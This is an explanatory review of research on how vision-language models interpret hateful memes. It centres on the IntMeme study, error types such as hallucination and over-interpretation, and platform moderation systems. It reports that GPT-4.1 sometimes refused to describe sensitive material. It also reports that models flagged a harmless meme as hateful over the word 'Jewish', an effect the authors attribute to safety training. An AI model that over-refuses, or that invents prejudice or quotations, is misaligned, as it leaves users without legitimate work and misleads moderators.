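# Hallucinated and inaccurate interpretations of memes by zero-shot vision-language models, and the risk of stereotyping

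## What does it mean for a model to interpret a meme?

Internet memes are images, usually with overlaid text, whose message depends on the two together and often on shared cultural knowledge. Most are jokes. Some are hateful, meaning that they attack or demean people for a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or disability. Social media companies handle far too many images for people to check each one, so researchers have built software to sort hateful memes from harmless ones. Much of the recent work uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate text. Besides labeling a meme, such a model can generate an interpretation when a user asks what the meme means, in the form of a few sentences about what the picture shows, what the joke is and whom it attacks.

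A model can misinterpret a meme by mistaking one object or group for another, taking a joke literally, or hallucinating, which means adding content that neither the meme nor the facts behind it support. These mistakes matter most in content moderation, where platforms decide which posts break their rules. A false explanation of whom a meme attacks and why can introduce a stereotype (a generalised belief about the members of a social group) into that decision.

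### Meaning that neither half carries

An invented meme has the words "So glad we took the scenic route" on a photograph of cars standing bumper to bumper in the rain. The words alone are a cheerful remark about a drive, and the photograph alone just shows a traffic jam. A reader has to combine them to see the sarcastic complaint. The sarcasm would disappear if the photograph showed a mountain lake, and the meme would become a notice if the words on the traffic jam were "Roadworks until Friday".

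Hateful memes can work the same way. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook's AI group, illustrates this with a meme that is merely mean, which puts "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. If the picture showed roses instead, the insult would be gone. A classifier that processes only the words cannot tell the two apart. It may still score well on a badly built test if words such as "black" or "white" happen to appear more often in the hateful examples, because it can learn that pattern without combining picture and text.

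To block the shortcut, Kiela and colleagues built their dataset, Hateful Memes, around benign confounders. A benign confounder is a copy of a hateful meme with a minimal change to the picture or text that makes it harmless. When the dataset contains both a hateful meme and its copy with a new picture, the two have the same words but opposite labels, so a text-only classifier must get one of them wrong. Likewise, a picture-only classifier must get one wrong when the copy has new text. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only because of how the picture and text combine, and another 40% are benign confounders, half with a changed picture and half with changed text. Another 10% have a picture or text that is hateful on its own, and the remaining 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

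The first results, from 2020, supported the test's design. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Image-only classifiers scored about 52 to 53%, a text-only classifier 62.8%, and the best model combining both 69.5%. Human annotators scored 84.7%. Newer systems have since replaced those models, but the human score still matters because it means trained people disagreed with the official label on roughly one meme in seven. Some of what counts as a model's error on this dataset is therefore a disagreement about whether a meme is hateful.

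Annotators made the 10,000 memes by taking English-language memes from public social media groups in the United States and, for licensing reasons, rebuilding them with stock photographs that preserved the meaning. They left out memes with slurs, since a slur is hateful without any picture. The resulting memes are tidier than those that circulate online.

Three other datasets recur in this research. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) describes MAMI as a dataset about misogyny, with memes from social media and meme-making websites. HarMeme contains memes about COVID-19, which its makers labelled harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. HatReD adds human-written reasons to memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, and *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called it the only open dataset with such reasons.

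### From picture to sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. A photograph contains no tokens, so a vision-language model has to convert it. First, a neural network called an image encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers that represent its shapes, objects and layout. A projection then maps these lists into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted photograph and the user's instruction as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

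Mei and colleagues give the standard formula for that last step. If x stands for the meme together with the instruction, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The probability of each token depends on the meme, the instruction and every token the model has already produced. Suppose the answer to the traffic meme begins "The photo shows a". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps a high one to "traffic" and a low one to "parade". If "parade" is selected anyway, it joins the sequence and affects the probabilities of all later tokens, even though the picture shows no parade. The basic procedure has no step for correcting earlier tokens.

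Models differ in how visual information reaches the language model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, a paper on video moderation at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, compress the encoder's output before passing it to the language model, which keeps the sequence short when the input is many video frames. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, a paper from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, started from a model that feeds visual information through extra layers inside the language model. Both systems generate their text token by token.

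### Instructions, examples or training

A model can be given different amounts of preparation for interpreting memes. In zero-shot use, the prompt gives instructions, such as "explain what this meme means and whether it demeans anyone", but no worked examples, and the model has had no training on the task. In few-shot use, the prompt also includes a handful of memes with good answers. Both methods leave the model itself unchanged, whereas in fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's internal numbers by continuing its training on examples of the task.

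Hee and Lee preferred zero-shot use for memes. They argued that memes vary so much in topic, tone and culture that a small set of examples cannot represent them and may bias the model towards those examples. Zero-shot use also takes little setup, whereas training ByteDance's UNIVID took about 6.9 million samples and 120 hours on 32 high-end processors.

Yang and colleagues at ByteDance measured what share of the rule-breaking events in a set of videos each model's captions mentioned. The larger version of UNIVID, which was trained for moderation, mentioned 54.3%. An open model of similar design without that training mentioned 13.0%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4.1 mentioned 36.1%, partly, the team believed, because it sometimes refused to describe sensitive material. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without the moderation training, reached 55.1%, but cost about nineteen times as much to run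 as UNIVID. A Gemini model also judged the answers, which may have raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Even so, the results varied so much between models that "zero-shot" should not be treated as a fixed level of quality.

The categories can also overlap. One component of ByteDance's system is a fine-tuned model whose prompt includes the three most similar past violations, so it combines fine-tuning with few-shot prompting.

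### Label first or interpretation first

The simplest output for a moderation system is a label, "hateful" or "not hateful". The system can also give a justification for the label. If the model generates the label first, the justification cannot have influenced it. The model is then generating text to fit the label, and that text may sound convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the model chose the label.

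Mei and colleagues call the reverse order "Explain-then-Detect": the model first generates an explanation, then a label that depends on it. Lu and colleagues encountered the difference while preparing training data at Kuaishou. They gave a model videos with the correct violation tags and had it generate reasons for the tags. They judged these reasons insufficient for training a moderator because the analysis went from outcome to cause. So they added a process that rearranged the material into the order a moderator would need, starting with a description of the video and ending with the verdict.

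Hee and Lee separate the steps further in their IntMeme system, where a vision-language model writes the interpretation without knowing the correct label and a separate classifier then processes it. The classifier also receives the meme itself, as a precaution against misleading interpretations. This precaution is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell why a meme got its label, because the classifier may have relied on something other than the interpretation.

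The longer output can help both moderators and users. A moderator who saw only the label "hateful" on the traffic meme would be baffled, and would have to work out the joke from scratch to check it. Mei and colleagues cite research in which moderators needed to know the type of attack and the grounds for the warning to work efficiently. Users who appeal also need an explanation, because it is hard to contest a removal without knowing what the platform took the post to mean. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, listed better explanations to users among the potential benefits of language models, and hallucination, bias and difficulty with sarcasm, humour and coded language among the risks.

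Other software can use the text too. ByteDance's system stores UNIVID's captions for later filters and classifiers to use, and Yang and colleagues report that the one model replaced more than 1,000 separate classifiers, each for a single policy. However, an invented detail in a caption can now reach every component that uses the caption. On harmless videos, human-corrected reference captions supported 82.3% of the events in the captions from UNIVID's larger version. Some of the remaining 17.7% may be true details that the references left out, but that share is high enough to matter when so much depends on a single caption.

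### What platforms use now

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is moving towards using language models in content moderation. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which large language models detected celebrity impersonation better than the company's existing automation and its human reviewers. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation contractors. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it promised to switch only where the new systems had consistently outperformed the old ones, and to keep people in charge of the most consequential decisions. The early results reported there concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, with no mention of memes.

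Meta has since used language models to moderate content outside tests. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year, Meta credits them with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Press accounts suggest a faster change than the official ones. Hutchinson (2026), relaying reporting by Axios in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, writes that the company said in June that AI was doing half of its content review.

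How well AI content moderation works is in dispute. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian investigation in which Meta employees complained that the company's AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both claims could be true, because average performance across all violations can improve while performance on posts that depend on irony gets worse. Neither the complaint nor the reply is specifically about memes.

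TikTok comes closer to using a model as an interpreter. In its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, the company wrote that it was "starting to use" large language models in moderation. It gave the example of misinformation, where models that process images can extract the factual claims from a video for moderators to assess one by one. The same filing lists hate speech among the subjects that call for human attention to context and nuance.

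Company engineers give the fullest descriptions of deployed systems, and these concern videos. Lu and colleagues report that Kuaishou has fully deployed its moderation model, and that user reports of videos fell by 20% in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a service on live users. Yang and colleagues write that UNIVID is fully integrated into ByteDance's platform, but don't name the platform. Their main result, a 42.7% relative fall in views of violating videos that moderation misses, comes from a simulated evaluation. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes another live video system, which increased enforcement actions by an average of 41% across 12 kinds of violation. Kuaishou and ByteDance both trained their models for moderation.

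The evidence for using zero-shot models to explain hateful memes to moderators comes from research papers. Hee and Lee tested their interpretations in a simulated moderation process. Mei and colleagues trained their model rather than using it zero-shot, and tested it on three meme datasets. In October 2026 the Oversight Board was still asking the public for research on moderating images and video with language models, and for the best ways to prevent hallucinated outputs.

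## What did the study that raised the stereotype concern find?

The concern that wrong interpretations could reinforce stereotypes comes from the ethics statement at the end of the IntMeme paper, which Hee and Lee of the Singapore University of Technology and Design posted in February 2025. The paper's experiments tested whether a model's interpretations help a classifier detect hateful memes and whether people find the interpretations good, not whether wrong interpretations reinforce stereotypes.

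### From caption to label

Hee and Lee wanted to use large vision-language models without having to train them. But when used zero-shot, these models were often worse at labelling memes than small classifiers trained for the task, and their verdict could be spread across a long answer. IntMeme avoids both problems by using a smaller, trained classifier to assign the label.

Hee and Lee built one version on InstructBLIP and another on mPLUG-Owl, two open models from spring 2023 that much stronger ones have since overtaken. *mPLUG-Owl* (2023) trained its model in separate modules and found that it followed instructions about pictures better than its rivals of the time. *InstructBLIP* (2023), by Dai, Li and colleagues, describes a model that gives the user's instruction to both the language model and the component that extracts information from the picture, so the wording of a request affects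 which visual details reach the language model.

The chosen model first writes a caption for the meme. It then receives a prompt with that caption, the overlaid text, and a request to interpret the message and "any potential bias conveyed in the meme" in a three-sentence paragraph. Hee and Lee also gave mPLUG-Owl background instructions that describe an AI assistant helping a human content moderator. InstructBLIP does not accept such instructions.

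The second prompt presents the caption as fact, so if the caption calls an umbrella a gun, the interpretation starts from that mistake. The prompt also calls for a discussion of bias in every meme, including harmless ones. For the traffic jam meme from the previous section, the model would have to either find some bias to discuss or use part of its three sentences to say there is none. Hee and Lee did not test either effect.

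They set both models to choose the most probable token at every step, which makes the output repeatable, and capped the output at 256 tokens. They also barred any pair of consecutive tokens from appearing twice. This prevents the repetitive loops common in models of that generation, but it also stops a model from using a phrase such as "mental illness" a second time, so it has to use different words.

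Two encoders then turn the material into numbers. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, converts the interpretation into a list of numbers, I. FLAVA, a 2022 model that processes pictures and text together, converts the meme itself into another list, M. A final layer computes a score for each label:

O = σ(Wᵀ[M, I] + b)

Here [M, I] is the two lists joined end to end, W and b are numbers the system learns in training, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. Only the interpreting step is zero-shot, because Hee and Lee trained the encoders and the final layer on labelled memes (8,500 for Hateful Memes).

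### How much the interpretations helped

Hee and Lee's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, defines this as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which here means scoring a hateful meme higher than a harmless one. Guessing gives 50 out of 100, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

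Hee and Lee ran an ablation, removing parts of IntMeme one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also tried giving the meme and the interpretation to FLAVA together, without a separate encoder for the interpretation. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

| What the classifier received | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP's interpretation alone | 75.5 | 75.2 | 83.0 |
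| mPLUG-Owl's interpretation alone | 77.3 | 77.6 | 88.7 |
| Meme alone | 78.5 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| Meme and InstructBLIP's interpretation, separate encoders | 81.1 | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Meme and mPLUG-Owl's interpretation, separate encoders | 81.5 | 81.9 | 89.4 |
| Meme and InstructBLIP's interpretation, one encoder | 79.0 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| Meme and mPLUG-Owl's interpretation, one encoder | 79.5 | 81.2 | 89.1 |

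On Hateful Memes, adding an interpretation to the meme raised AUROC by 2.5 to 3 points, which is more than the scores varied between runs. Accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 71.5%, or about six more correct labels in a test set of 500. Any gains on MAMI and HarMeme were small enough to be due to chance, and InstructBLIP's interpretations slightly lowered the score on HarMeme. In Hee and Lee's own AUROC figures, the InstructBLIP version came just behind MOMENTA, an older system, on MAMI and just behind FLAVA on HarMeme, although they write that both versions beat all seven rival systems on all three datasets.

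A trained classifier can learn a lot from inaccurate text, so the scores of 75.5 and 77.3 for interpretations alone don't show that the interpretations were mostly correct, though Hee and Lee conclude that they were informative. When Dai and colleagues had InstructBLIP label Hateful Memes directly, without training it on the task, it reached an AUROC of only 54.1 to 59.6, depending on the language model inside it. InstructBLIP's interpretations became far more useful once RoBERTa had learned from thousands of labelled examples which words tend to accompany the label "hateful".

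Some of those words may have come straight from the meme, since the model had the overlaid text in its prompt and often quoted it. In 2020, Kiela and colleagues got an AUROC of 65 to 69 from a classifier that processed only the overlaid text. The interpretations scored roughly 6 to 12 points higher, which suggests they also conveyed something about the picture or the background. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and possibly the test memes differed. The ablation doesn't include a version of IntMeme in which RoBERTa received only the overlaid text, which would have settled the question.

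Hee and Lee think the ablation supports their safeguard of giving the classifier the meme as well as its interpretation. On Hateful Memes, removing the meme encoder lowered performance by 4.2 to 5.6 points, more than removing the interpretation did. They infer that the encoder "likely" makes up for inaccuracies and gaps in the interpretation. That is plausible, but an average over all memes can't confirm it, because the encoder might help just as much when the interpretation is perfect. Testing the inference would require sorting the test memes by interpretation quality and checking whether the encoder helps most where the interpretations are bad.

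The formula also limits what the safeguard can do. Before the last step squeezes the score into a fixed range, the score is the sum of one part that depends on the meme and another that depends on the interpretation. If the interpretation moves the score in the wrong direction, the meme's part can outweigh it. But no step compares the two, so the classifier can't detect that an interpretation contradicts the picture and give it less weight. The safeguard also doesn't help a moderator, who still gets the same misleading paragraph.

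IntMeme is out of date as a detector. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 91.1 on Hateful Memes for a fine-tuned vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, though perhaps on different test memes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, trained a successor of that model and reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with IntMeme's 71.5%. Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read as You See*, beat IntMeme's accuracy on Hateful Memes without training on memes. They used a small vision-language model to answer separate questions about the race, gender and other attributes of the people in each picture, then had a text-only language model, Mistral-12B, judge the resulting description zero-shot using written guidelines.

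### Ratings from three students

The human study is more relevant to the stereotype concern than the classification scores, which don't measure whether the interpretations were true. Hee and Lee had three university students rate the interpretations of 150 hateful memes (50 from each dataset) from 1 to 5 on five criteria. "Accuracy" here means how faithful an interpretation was to the meme's intended message. The students did two practice rounds to align their standards. Hee and Lee also mixed in 15 control questions, in which the interpretation belonged to a different meme and deserved a low score.

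The table shows the average rating for each criterion and how many of the 150 interpretations the three students rated 3 or below on average.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Interpretations averaging 3 or below | Remaining interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.78 | 38 | 112 |
| Accuracy | 3.21 | 66 | 84 |
| Cultural relevance | 3.38 | 63 | 87 |
| Helpfulness | 3.15 | 71 | 79 |
| Recognition of hateful elements | 3.23 | 67 | 83 |

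Hee and Lee write that most of the interpretations have "high quality and utility" and that the ratings show their success in conveying what the memes meant. These descriptions are generous, since the mean accuracy rating is barely above the middle of the scale and 44% of the interpretations scored 3 or below.

The original table also makes the results look better than they were. It labels the remaining interpretations as averaging "≥ 4", but three whole-number ratings can also average 3.33 or 3.67. The two bands add up to all 150 interpretations for every criterion, so the upper band must include these in-between scores. The median for accuracy was 3.33. Since 66 interpretations averaged 3 or below, at least ten of the other 84 must have averaged exactly 3.33. At most 74 interpretations, less than half, could therefore have averaged 4 or more on accuracy.

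In Hee and Lee's study, the most common accuracy score was 4, and the most common helpfulness score was a perfect 5. But the mean helpfulness score was only 3.15, so there must have been many poor interpretations alongside the excellent ones. This mixture may be worse for a moderator than uniform mediocrity, because nothing marks the bad interpretations as bad. The students rated the texts higher for clarity than for accuracy.

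A score of 3 or below doesn't mean that an interpretation was false, so the 66 can't be counted as errors. Hee and Lee don't report how the students scored the mismatched controls, how closely the students agreed with each other, or which of the two models wrote the rated interpretations. They present the study as part of a simulated moderation process, but the students rated texts and did not decide what to remove.

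The study's biggest gap is that all 150 memes were hateful, so there was bias for the model to find. Asking it to look for bias could do more damage with a harmless meme, if the model invents a prejudice. About half the memes in the Hateful Memes test set are harmless, but no one rated the model's interpretations of them.

### The Pride march meme

Hee and Lee discuss two interpretations in detail, both by mPLUG-Owl. One is of a meme that shows a girl holding a gun, with text that includes the words "white kids dreaming". The interpretation identified a stereotype that associates white people with guns and violence, and Hee and Lee judged that it captured the hateful implication.

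The other concerns a photograph of a large crowd on a street with rainbow flags. According to the interpretation, the overlaid text is a question about when the viewer last saw so many mentally ill people on a street. The meme's whole joke is to call the marchers mentally ill because they are at a Pride march.

The interpretation is nearly right at first, connecting the crowd and its flags with "a high prevalence of mental illness in the community". But it never mentions LGBTQ+ people or hostility towards them, so it misses the insult. Instead, it states that such a sight is uncommon and may be a cause for concern, that mental health issues can affect anyone, and that stigmatizing language can lead to discrimination against people with mental disorders. Hee and Lee acknowledge that the misunderstanding "completely alters the implicit hate message", but add that the text at least discourages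 prejudice against people with mental disorders.

IntMeme still labelled the meme correctly. A wrong interpretation can lead to a right label partly because rules on hate speech cover many groups. The definition that Kiela and colleagues gave their annotators includes attacks based on sexual orientation and on disability or disease. Under that definition the meme would be hateful on either reading, so checking only the label would not reveal that the interpretation had the wrong target. However, Hee and Lee's wording seems to place this meme in MAMI, where the label is about misogyny, and in that case neither reading explains the label.

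To see which parts of the interpretation influenced the classifier, Hee and Lee used a method called LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many copies of a text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy and records the score. It then looks for a simple formula g, in which each word has a fixed weight, that comes as close as possible to the classifier's real scores f. For a text, it picks a limited number of words and chooses their weights to minimize

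Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. Suppose the full interpretation scores 0.9 for "hateful", copies without "ill" score around 0.6, and copies without "crowd" stay at 0.9. The word "ill" then gets a large weight and "crowd" almost none.

For the Pride meme, the most influential words included "mentally", "mental" and "ill". Hee and Lee argue that LIME's results show how interpretations clarify a decision, because many of the influential words in the two cases were absent from the memes' text. But "mentally" and "ill" were in the Pride meme's text, if the interpretation quotes it correctly. The classifier may have reacted to an insulting phrase regardless of whom it insulted. If so, the same words could push it towards "hateful" on a harmless meme about mental health, a case Hee and Lee didn't test.

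Ribeiro and colleagues had found a similar problem in a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME may also have exposed a bad reason behind a good result in the Pride case, although Hee and Lee count that result in IntMeme's favour.

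LIME's formula describes the classifier's behaviour only for texts close to the one under study, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if that behaviour is complicated enough, there may be no simple formula that fits it. Hee and Lee applied LIME only to the interpretation, although the meme encoder also contributed to the score. Xu and colleagues argue that systems like IntMeme, in which a large model writes text for a separate classifier, do not directly explain the prediction. A moderator reviewing the Pride meme would see the label "hateful" above a paragraph about mental health stigma, and would naturally assume that the paragraph gave the reason for the label.

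The two cases are also a favourable sample. Hee and Lee drew them at random, but only from hateful memes that FLAVA had labelled wrongly and IntMeme correctly. IntMeme mislabelled more than a quarter of the Hateful Memes test set. That group includes any memes that FLAVA would have labelled correctly but IntMeme got wrong because of a bad interpretation, and the paper shows none of these. One of the two interpretations was badly wrong even though IntMeme labelled both memes correctly, but two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

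### What the ethical statement adds

From their own inspection, Hee and Lee list three recurring faults: the models misidentified things in the picture, took sarcasm and wordplay literally, and sometimes stopped before the interpretation was complete. Hee and Lee give no counts, so it is unclear which fault was most common. The Pride interpretation fits the list only loosely, because the model recognized the flags and the crowd but did not connect the insult to the people in the photograph.

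In their ethical statement, Hee and Lee warn that irrelevant or inaccurate interpretations "could inadvertently perpetuate stereotypes or biases about certain social groups". No experiment in the paper tests this. The students rated whether an interpretation identified the hateful elements of a meme, but not whether it added a demeaning claim. A test of stereotyping might compare interpretations of memes that are identical except for the group they show, or count how often a false interpretation attributes a bad trait to a group. The two works that Hee and Lee cite for the warning, one on summarization and the other a survey of hallucination in generated text, are about models producing unsupported content. They make it credible that interpretations will sometimes be wrong, but the claim that wrong interpretations could reinforce stereotypes is Hee and Lee's own conjecture.

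Hee and Lee also call the problem "inherent" in using these models zero-shot. This too is an opinion, because the paper has no trained interpreter to compare with. It is in tension with another passage in the same statement, where they recommend zero-shot use because a model not trained on a specific kind of meme is less likely to absorb biases against particular groups. Both claims could be true if training on memes made models invent less but also taught them prejudices from the training examples. Both ways of using a model would then carry some risk of stereotyping, and they acknowledge that general-purpose models may have biases of their own.

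The researchers responded to inaccuracy by making the classifier's decisions easier to explain. For future work, they suggested retrieval, in which the model receives outside text, such as web pages, before it answers, but they didn't build or test such a system. They also worried that people could use the interpretations to make more hateful memes, but judged that the benefits to moderators far outweighed this risk.

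## In what ways can an interpretation be wrong?

Hee and Lee's list of faults (misidentified objects, literal readings and unfinished texts) does not cover phrases the model made up or insults it read into harmless jokes. Later studies give examples of both. The table below lists seven kinds of error and what a person would need to catch each one.

| Error | Definition | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
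| Misidentified element | The interpretation takes an object, gesture or word in the meme for a different one. | The meme |
| Hallucination | It includes a phrase, object, event or backstory that neither the meme nor the facts behind it support. | The meme, and sometimes outside sources |
| Wrong name | It names the wrong person, work or group as the one that the meme shows, alludes to or attacks. | Knowledge of the right one |
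| Missing background knowledge | It describes the contents correctly but lacks an outside fact on which the message depends. | That fact |
| Literal reading | It takes irony or wordplay at face value. | An ear for the tone |
| Over-interpretation | It finds an insult, sarcasm or some other hidden message in contents that don't carry one. | Familiarity with how people use such memes |
| Omission | It leaves out a part of the picture, text or joke without which the message changes. | The meme |

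*MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a study of South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English, used seven categories similar to these. Two annotators gave each faulty explanation a single category, choosing the one most responsible for the failure when several applied. This makes errors simple to count but hides how one leads to another, as when a model misidentifies a gesture and then infers a false message from it.

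Studies also draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Dipto and colleagues count an invented object as a failure of visual grounding and reserve "hallucination" for made-up names, events and backstories. Under the classification above, both are hallucinations. Dipto and colleagues also have a category for linguistic failures. Here, romanized Bengali mistaken for English is a misidentified element, and a missed pun is a literal reading.

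All seven definitions describe the text of an interpretation, which may not reflect what the model can do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran four small, since superseded models (LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. They studied the models' justifications, mainly for memes that the models had labelled wrongly. Given instructions alone, LLaVA-7B recognized Nazi soldiers in the photograph of a meme with a joke about the Holocaust. With three worked examples in the prompt, it described "a black and white photo of people" and called the meme harmless. The second answer lacks background knowledge needed to understand the meme, even though the model evidently had it.

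### Getting the contents wrong

*I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models from 2025 could detect and explain irony, metaphor and other figurative meaning in memes. In one meme, a finger lifts a cat's nose, opening its mouth as if to say "A". Aya-Vision 32B mistook this for a hushing gesture and explained the finger as a visual metaphor for silence. Zhou and colleagues point out that people hush with an upright finger in front of the mouth. The model had correctly identified the finger, the cat and the mouth, so checking a list of objects against the picture would not have caught the error.

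A visual mistake can also lead a model to explain a completely different joke. In an example from Dipto and colleagues, a cartoon is about pulling one long-sleeved top over another, which makes the inner sleeve bunch up at the elbow. A model wrote that the pulled-up sleeve revealed sweat stains, and that the joke was about sweating in sweaters when the season changes. This explanation is plausible enough that someone who had not seen the cartoon would have no reason to doubt it.

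In both cases the model mistook something that was in the picture, whereas a hallucination has no basis in it. When LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme about feminists as hateful, it cited the phrase "the most dangerous people on the planet", which Chowdhury and colleagues could not find anywhere in the meme. A moderator can easily check an invented quotation by looking at the meme, but an invented backstory takes more work to check because the moderator has to search for an event that may never have happened.

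Another reason wrong names are hard to catch is that a precise name suggests knowledge. Dipto and colleagues describe a model that recognizes a meme is about a cricketer but names the wrong player. This was the most common kind of error for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on their English and Hindi memes. A wrong name matters more when it misidentifies the meme's target. Pan and colleagues describe a meme that annotators had labelled harmful to President Biden. Their system took the target to be the LGBTQ+ community and labelled the meme harmless. Because the system chose its guidelines according to the target, it also applied the wrong guidelines.

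An omission can reverse a meme's meaning even if every statement in the interpretation is true. One of Zhou and colleagues' memes shows water spilling away before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled it metaphorical, but they overlooked the spill. One said the picture was "symbolizing how information is absorbed and processed", which is the opposite of the point. Dipto and colleagues report a less serious omission, involving a meme about fitting in at the office that shows an orange segment wedged into a head of garlic. A model explained that the garlic's smell and papery skin stood for a tough or dull workplace, but it never mentioned the orange, which represents the employee.

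### Getting the message wrong

A model can describe everything in a meme correctly and still not understand it. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 1,253 Chinese and English memes, many about anime, comics and games. It scores each explanation separately on the visible contents, the names, the background knowledge and the reasoning that connects them. In the paper's opening example, Zhuge Liang, a character in the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, holds an Oscar after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral. The joke is that his weeping at the funeral was fine acting. A model correctly described an ancient Chinese official with an Oscar statuette but interpreted the scene as being about political scheming.

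Hateful memes often depend on background knowledge too. All four models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested labelled a meme mocking a child with cancer as harmless. LLaVA-7B took the joke to be about the man in the picture. Qwen2-7B recognised that the meme involved a child and the child's appearance, but did not connect the appearance with illness. Training does not remove the problem entirely. Most of the memes that Mei and colleagues' trained model still got wrong needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning to uncover the intent.

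The missing knowledge can be social rather than encyclopedic. One of Zhou and colleagues' memes makes fun of people who happily spend $1,000 on a phone and then resent paying 99 cents for an app. Half of the models failed to explain it. The meme gives the prices, but a reader has to know that people behave this way and find it a little ridiculous. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of social experience, but they did not test that explanation.

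A model may also supply a wrong association when it misses the intended one. Pan and colleagues show a meme in which the word "plane" alludes to terrorism. Without written guidelines on what to look for, their language model took the meme to be about owning a plane and brought in a stereotype of Middle Eastern people as wealthy. The model recognized the allusion once they added the guidelines.

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate literal reading with a meme that puts the words "family trip in Mexico" on a distressing photograph of an immigrant family. Claude 3 Haiku wrote that the image and text describe a family trip to Mexico, and labelled the meme harmless. Qwen2-7B did better, although Chowdhury and colleagues treat its answer as the same kind of failure. It described a border agent with a group of people who were probably immigrants and noted that the words were "humorous or ironic",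 but found nothing offensive in the meme. This is an omission, because the answer mentions the irony but not whom it mocks.

Over-interpretation is the opposite failure. The "Success Kid" meme shows a baby with a determined expression. Zhou and colleagues used a version with the words "Planning Like A Boss", which is meant to be motivating. Gemma 3 12B labelled it sarcastic, on the grounds that the baby's expression contrasts with "the often chaotic reality of planning". Planning is often chaotic, but nothing in the meme suggests that chaos.

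In hate speech detection, this kind of error means accusing someone of prejudice. LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both labelled as hateful a harmless meme that contained the word "Jewish". LLaVA-7B described the text as a derogatory statement about a person's religion, and Claude 3 Haiku described the meme as containing stereotypical and offensive language about a religious or ethnic group. Chowdhury and colleagues believe the word triggered both answers because safety training had made the models overly sensitive to it. That is plausible, but they did not run the simple test of replacing the word and trying the meme again.

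They also describe the derogatory language as hallucinated. That is right if the models were referring to words that aren't in the meme, but if they misjudged its actual words, the error was over-interpretation. Neither justification quotes anything, so it is impossible to tell which happened. Requiring a model to quote the words it objects to would make the two errors easier to tell apart.

### When does an inference become a hallucination?

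A useful interpretation has to go beyond what the meme shows. Zhou and colleagues took their paper's title from a meme that pairs a grumpy cat with the words "I came, I saw, I complained". To explain the joke, a model has to mention Julius Caesar, who appears in neither the picture nor the text. Yet they define an explanation as faithful only if the picture or text supports every part of it. Under a strict reading of that definition, mentioning Caesar would make the explanation unfaithful.

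Researchers in automatic summarization faced this problem earlier. *FaithBench* (2024) explains that "hallucination" can mean that a statement is false, or that it departs from the material the model was given. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls content a "factual hallucination" if it is correct but a reader could not infer it from the source document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) argues that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and are factual "with respect to the document and the associated background knowledge".

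The case for allowing outside facts is stronger for memes than for summaries, which can usually do without them. The Caesar meme, for example, cannot be interpreted without outside facts. The table therefore defines hallucination in terms of both the meme and the facts behind it.

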